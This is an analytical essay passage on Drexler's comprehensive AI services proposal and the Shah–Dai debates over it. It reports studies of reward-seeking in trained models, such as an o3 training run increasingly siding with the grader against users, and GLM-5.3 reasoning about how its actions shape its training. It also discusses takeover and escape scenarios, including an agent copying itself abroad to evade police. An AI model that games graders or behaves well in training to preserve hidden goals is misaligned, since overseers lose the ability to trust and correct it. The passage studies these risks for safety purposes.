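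Shah replied that he "definitely said the wrong thing there". He said the subgoals were now "one level up", because they belonged to the plan and not to the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why. He suggested that the problem arises only if someone tells the planner to maximise an outcome, and that it should be easier to ask a planner for something "interpreted pragmatically and not literally". He also suggested that people can read a plan, or check it with a model of human approval, while an AGI agent of the kind Drexler describes would hide its plans and resist any change to its goal.

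Inspection is an advantage, but a harmful plan can look harmless. A reader would reject "release the virus" but might approve an order for laboratory supplies whose purpose only becomes clear forty steps later. Developers must also keep inspecting plans when skipping the check would save time. Shah thought they might, if checking was easy enough to become standard practice. Dai asked whether this was an important point that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and that the arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

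Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would want people to divide it into narrower tasks. McCluskey considered a goal bounded if it concerned only particular outputs of a particular process. The cancer planner's goal is not bounded in this sense, but the planner still meets Shah's definition of a service. Shah confirmed that his claims about services also covered systems that make plans.

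After rereading section 27, McCluskey came to think that Drexler expected "senior human decision makers" to have a strategic planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and that they would probably restrict who else could use it. He suspected Drexler of being deliberately vague about its other safeguards. If McCluskey is right, the bounds on the most powerful planner's task wouldn't be enough to keep it safe, so people would rely on access controls.

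### Evidence from trained models

Drexler titled section 18 "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". He is still right that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks them, but researchers found in 2026 that it sometimes does.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that developed the model's abilities without safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model did what people wanted or what it predicted would get a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to create a conflict between them.

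They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents because stating such a preference in a model's instructions may reveal that it is being tested. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

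| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The team found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known authority, and the test correctly identified that authority.

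The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

A model can seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but decides that a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason. This is a problem for the racing-car argument because a programming test is a bounded task, yet optimisation can still focus a system on the grader instead of the work.

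However, a model that pursues only a high score on the current exercise doesn't need a ten-year plan. The o3 study doesn't distinguish such a model from one that satisfies the grader to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the first kind. A model with a secret long-term goal needs extra reasoning to decide when satisfying the grader serves that goal. If training never uses that reasoning, it may weaken, much as Drexler would predict.

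Other work examines why reward-seeking might spread at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a fixed set of possible responses, its simplest form is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*)

where *s* measures how strongly a response shows some trait, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. Suppose 20% of a model's responses involve thinking about the grader, and training makes those responses 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share rises to 30%. It doesn't matter whether anyone meant to reward the trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that merely accompanied good actions became more common, and those that accompanied bad actions became rarer. Unrewarded traits also spread this way in small language models.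 Optimisation can therefore preserve something the task doesn't need if it tends to come with success.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more detailed framework for these pressures and tests it on real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model spends 1,000 practice rounds on one game, a trick for that game can be reinforced in all 1,000. If the rounds are split equally among 100 games, each trick can be reinforced in only ten, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In an earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety could likewise make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

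This supports Drexler's preference for narrow services, since a system trained on one task would have less to gain from a general strategy. But a coding assistant adapted from a general model may keep habits it learned in thousands of other environments, even if its job is bounded. The theory doesn't show that those habits will include long-term goals.

GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, provides more direct evidence of thinking beyond the task. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests in which the model reasoned about its own training without being asked. The tests didn't mention training or future models. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark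 and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders.

A system can therefore consider consequences beyond the end of its task even when the task gives it no reason to. The model only occasionally reasoned this way, and it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. It wasn't caught hiding a goal of its own, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so as to keep those goals. Højmark and Newman want developers to look for this reasoning throughout training and to tell the public if they find it.

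## Would services arrive before agents and leave time to prepare?

Drexler expects that somebody will build AGI agents unless people prevent it, so his safety case depends partly on when they appear. In section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, titled "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability", he argues that people could have defences ready by then. Wei Dai didn't see why there would be time to build those defences.

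### Drexler's four steps

The argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligent services can exist before any AGI agent does.
2. People could use those services to strengthen their defences.
3. With no such agent around to interfere, they could prepare very thoroughly. Drexler calls this unopposed preparation.
4. Strong enough defences could contain the agents that appear later, including agents that don't share human values.

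Drexler points out that societies already rely on defensive services, from local police to arms control. But many nominally defensive weapons can also be used to attack, so one country's preparations alarm its neighbours, who then arm themselves. He imagines security services that could only defend.

AI systems would design these defences through simulated competition, with one side inventing attacks and the other inventing protections. The simulations could give the attackers better technology and the defenders far more resources. People would then deploy the winning designs before a real threat existed, and monitor for dangerous physical capabilities. This monitoring would require only a reliable upper limit on what an agent could physically do, not knowledge of what it wanted.

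Drexler also argues that superintelligence wouldn't by itself make an agent unstoppable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes "superpowers" such as hacking and strategic planning, but an agent has one only if its ability far exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A brilliant hacker has no superpower if the defenders are equally brilliant and have more computers. Drexler adds that some operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees. Those guarantees cover only the software, so an attacker could still talk an employee into giving away a password.

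He calls this an abstract sketch and sets aside the politics of getting there, but compares it with a familiar alternative in which one AGI agent with the right values takes control of the world. He thinks people could never agree on those values or trust the agent, and that powerful governments would try to stop it. Some governments would surely also resist a worldwide surveillance system, even a purely defensive one.

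### Dai's objection

Dai asked why someone wouldn't make an AGI by "cobbling together a bunch of AI services", or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as superintelligent services, leaving no period of unopposed preparation. Drexler writes in section 29 that comprehensive services could build such agents unless somebody imposed constraints.

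Let *S* be the date when services become good enough to design the defences, *A* the date when the first dangerous agent appears, and *D* the time it takes to build the defences. Drexler needs

*A* − *S* ≥ *D*

Suppose services arrive in January 2030 and defences take three years to build from then. If somebody assembles an agent in June 2030, services will have come first, but the defences will still be more than two years from completion.

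*D* could be long. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) warns that human institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, and offers aviation as a comparison. About one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly 100. Superintelligent services could do the design work much faster, but they would also speed up the design of agents, and building factories and sensors and negotiating treaties would still take time.

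Drexler argued in section 12 that AGI agents offer no compelling value. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared would be a compelling motive for many people. One reader of Drexler's 2023 review of the report said that services might meet all the needs of the productive economy, but a person who wants more money would still value an agent that could earn it without supervision.

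The commenter ryan_b still saw a practical benefit in services, because money and researchers devoted to them aren't going toward an unbounded agent. That could delay agents, but Dai's objection still applies if even one group goes ahead.

### Shah's replies

Shah first answered on Drexler's behalf that services could do any task an agent could, but added that he himself disagreed because unified agents seemed to work better. He also suspected Drexler would say that building an agent quickly wouldn't let anyone take over the world, since the agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. People might try to take over using services alone, but Shah thought section 32 was about accidents, not malicious use.

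The essay *Drexler on AI Risk* describes how such an attempt might go. The United States makes a breakthrough in hardware for neural networks and keeps it secret. Even if the software for its services leaks, no other country has the machines to run it, so the United States can use the services to dominate other countries. Drexler accepts, in sections 31 and 34, that fast progress could open a wide gap between the leader and everyone else. Rival governments might then oppose preparation even if no AGI agent does.

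Dai thought Shah's answer didn't fit Drexler's text. He argued that if agents would add so little, ordinary police and armies equipped with services could deal with them, and Drexler wouldn't need a long section on special defences. Shah replied that section 32 was probably a response to him and others, who had kept telling Drexler that integrated agents would perform better. He regarded the early chapters as Drexler's core model and the later ones as answers to particular arguments.

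Section 32 is therefore a fallback in case the critics are right about performance. But if they are right, people have a stronger reason to build agents and to build them early, so the delay that the fallback depends on is least likely in that case.

Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected AGI agents to need conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Shah suggested one reason to think so, which was that the techniques of 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to get very long-term planning. The only route he found both concrete and plausible was to train a system by trial and error in an environment so complex that only a long-term planner could do well.

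Dai answered that plenty of other things were unclear too, and that comprehensive services would need breakthroughs of their own. He asked why the breakthrough in long-term planning should come last. Shah shared the intuition that long-term planning was hard in some more fundamental way, but he didn't really know why. He suggested that people usually build complicated things by joining parts they understand, which suits services better than very long-term planning. He had conceded that Drexler's arguments wouldn't persuade everyone, but he maintained that they were real arguments, expressed in a different vocabulary from the one most of the field used.

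Dai asked where to find them, and Shah listed six sections after skimming the table of contents. Dai replied that most of them supported only the claim that agents wouldn't come *earlier* than comprehensive services. In the terms above, that is *A* ≥ *S*, which holds even if both arrive on the same day. Only section 13 seemed to go further. Drexler says there that an AGI agent must combine all its abilities in a single, autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai couldn't see why that would add much difficulty when someone could connect a plan maker to a plan executor and give them internet access.

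Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call the assembled system an AGI agent, because Drexler used that term for a system trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, whereas the assembled system's aims would depend on what somebody asked it to do. This distinction may make Drexler right about which comes first, but it doesn't provide any time to prepare. If somebody asked the assembled system for something catastrophic, the defences would still have to stop it.

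Drexler did consider what developers could do if services did not arrive comfortably ahead of agents. In section 30 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he imagines developers on the verge of creating opaque, self-improving systems they can't trust. They could return to earlier saved versions and make many systems compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. Selecting for compactness would remove knowledge of history, geography and chemistry, so the program would have nothing to base a dangerous plan on. A careful laboratory might take these steps, but Dai was worried about a developer in a hurry.

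The best defence of Drexler's approach came from the commenter litvand, who accepted that agents could probably improve faster than services in the long run. But litvand argued that any safe AI would tend to improve more slowly than an unsafe one, because its goal is more complicated and human oversight takes time. Every safety plan therefore needs a head start, which would be easier to get if services came first. The size of that head start would still matter.

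### Could services do the policing?

A commenter called avturchin argued that even if one group of developers builds only safe services, others could still build dangerous agents. Somebody would have to police them, and "AI police" made of services might be less effective than police who were agents. Dai thought this likely because services, unlike agents, are bounded by definition.

Shah answered that checking surveillance for rule-breaking is quite a bounded task, and that people were already automating it. Dai asked what would happen to threats that slipped past the surveillance. Shah admitted that dealing with them was one of several policing tasks that were less clearly bounded. He hoped that people could divide even a job like "be the police" into subtasks that "no longer look agential". He connected this to Factored Cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting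 them into small pieces and working on each one separately.

Suppose the police suspect that an unauthorised agent is running in a rented data centre. One service could flag the unusual electricity use, another trace the customer, and a third draft the warrant, all of which are bounded tasks. But if the agent copies itself to another country while the warrant is being signed, somebody has to notice and change the plan, perhaps many times, until the threat is over. A person assisted by services could do this, but might be too slow.

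In 2023, one critic of Drexler's review argued that a team of separate services would take longer than a unified agent to observe a situation, decide and act, and so wanted trustworthy "guardian" agents. Drexler had allowed for fast automated tactics while people chose the strategy. This would help if the defenders had worked out their responses in advance, but it would help less against an attack nobody had planned for. The case for bounded policing therefore also relies on having had time to prepare.

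### Human safety problems

Dai's second complaint was that the report treated human safety problems much like misuse. Dai used the term for cases in which people's own judgement or values fail. Dai wanted researchers to ask how to design humans and AI together to minimise the total risk.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai asked how to prevent even "aligned" AI systems from unintentionally corrupting human values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs designed to fool them or in conditions unlike their training, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Elsewhere he gave the example of a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to save the game and switch it off, and whether the answer changes if there is no plan to resume it or if an identical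 copy is running on the same machine. Human instincts developed in a much narrower range of situations, and someone could answer badly without meaning harm.

Drexler wrote to Dai that these problems were "critically important", and Dai was disappointed that the final report didn't say more about them. Drexler had little time to add more, because Dai's two posts on the subject appeared on 13 and 16 December 2018, according to the index page *Human-AI Safety*. By then Drexler had released his last draft, and the report came out weeks later.

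Shah hoped for helpful services, such as ones that point out people's blind spots or warn when a plan would close off future options, and he asked Dai to suggest more. Dai was wary of listing helpful services before knowing whether anyone could build them or trust their answers. Shah had already admitted that he couldn't say how to build them, and he replied that he was only asking for ideas at this stage.

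Shah compared CAIS to iterated amplification to explain why he still expected progress. Iterated amplification is a proposed way of building capable AI by breaking a hard question into easier ones, and breaking those down in turn, until a basic system can answer each one. "Should the town build this bridge?" might become questions about traffic, cost and soil, and the soil question might become a request to interpret one set of drilling samples. Shah thought something similar would happen across the whole field without anyone organising it. At any given time, people would combine existing services in a tree one or two levels deep, and they could take on more complex tasks as the services improved.

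Dai thought this was a sensible view, but it raised a new worry for him. The services most important for safety might appear only near the top of the tree, or never fit into it, after simpler services were already widely available and hard to restrict. For instance, a service that designs proteins might arrive years before one that can judge whether society is ready for cheap protein design. Shah agreed, and said he didn't think anyone was arguing otherwise. Dai's worry weakens the case for unopposed preparation even if no AGI agent ever appears, because people would be preparing with powerful tools but without the advice they most needed.

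### What had happened by 2026

In his 2023 review, Drexler skipped sections 26 to 37 as too broad and forward-looking or outside the review's focus, so he didn't revisit unopposed preparation. But in his comment on section 12, he wrote that the world so far looked like one of AI services, but that language models suggested general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". He also thought their development seemed likely, even though services had made them less valuable. In 2019 he had already expected people to build AGI agents. What he newly conceded was that building them might be easier, which would shorten the time between the arrival of services and agents.

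In a reply under *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah said agents would arrive first if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", because somebody would then build an agent to capture economic benefits that services hadn't already provided. Language models aren't quite such an algorithm, but the same basic training methods now produce systems that translate, write software and do research.

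By late 2026, these general systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and doing a growing share of the research.

Faster research doesn't necessarily help the defenders. Suppose the defences need one year of design and two years of construction, and the first dangerous agent is three years of research away, so the defences would be ready just in time. If automation halves the time needed for design and research but not for construction, the agent arrives after a year and a half, one year before the defences are ready.

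As Drexler predicted, companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and no system has to rewrite itself. But general agents arrived along with this automation and are doing much of the work under human supervision, whereas he expected automated research to produce a broad range of services first and general agents possibly later. Many of these agents resemble the system Dai described in 2019, a planner connected to tools and the internet.

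Current AI systems aren't AGI agents in Drexler's full sense, because nobody has shown that they pursue long-term goals of their own. They also can't yet do everything better than people, so there may still be time to build defences before a much more dangerous system exists. But anyone preparing now does so while others use the same general models to build more capable agents.

If the order in which technologies arrive doesn't leave enough time to prepare, governments could try to gain more by slowing automated AI research. Any limits would have to work on developers who don't want to slow down, including those who see others' restraint as a chance to get ahead.
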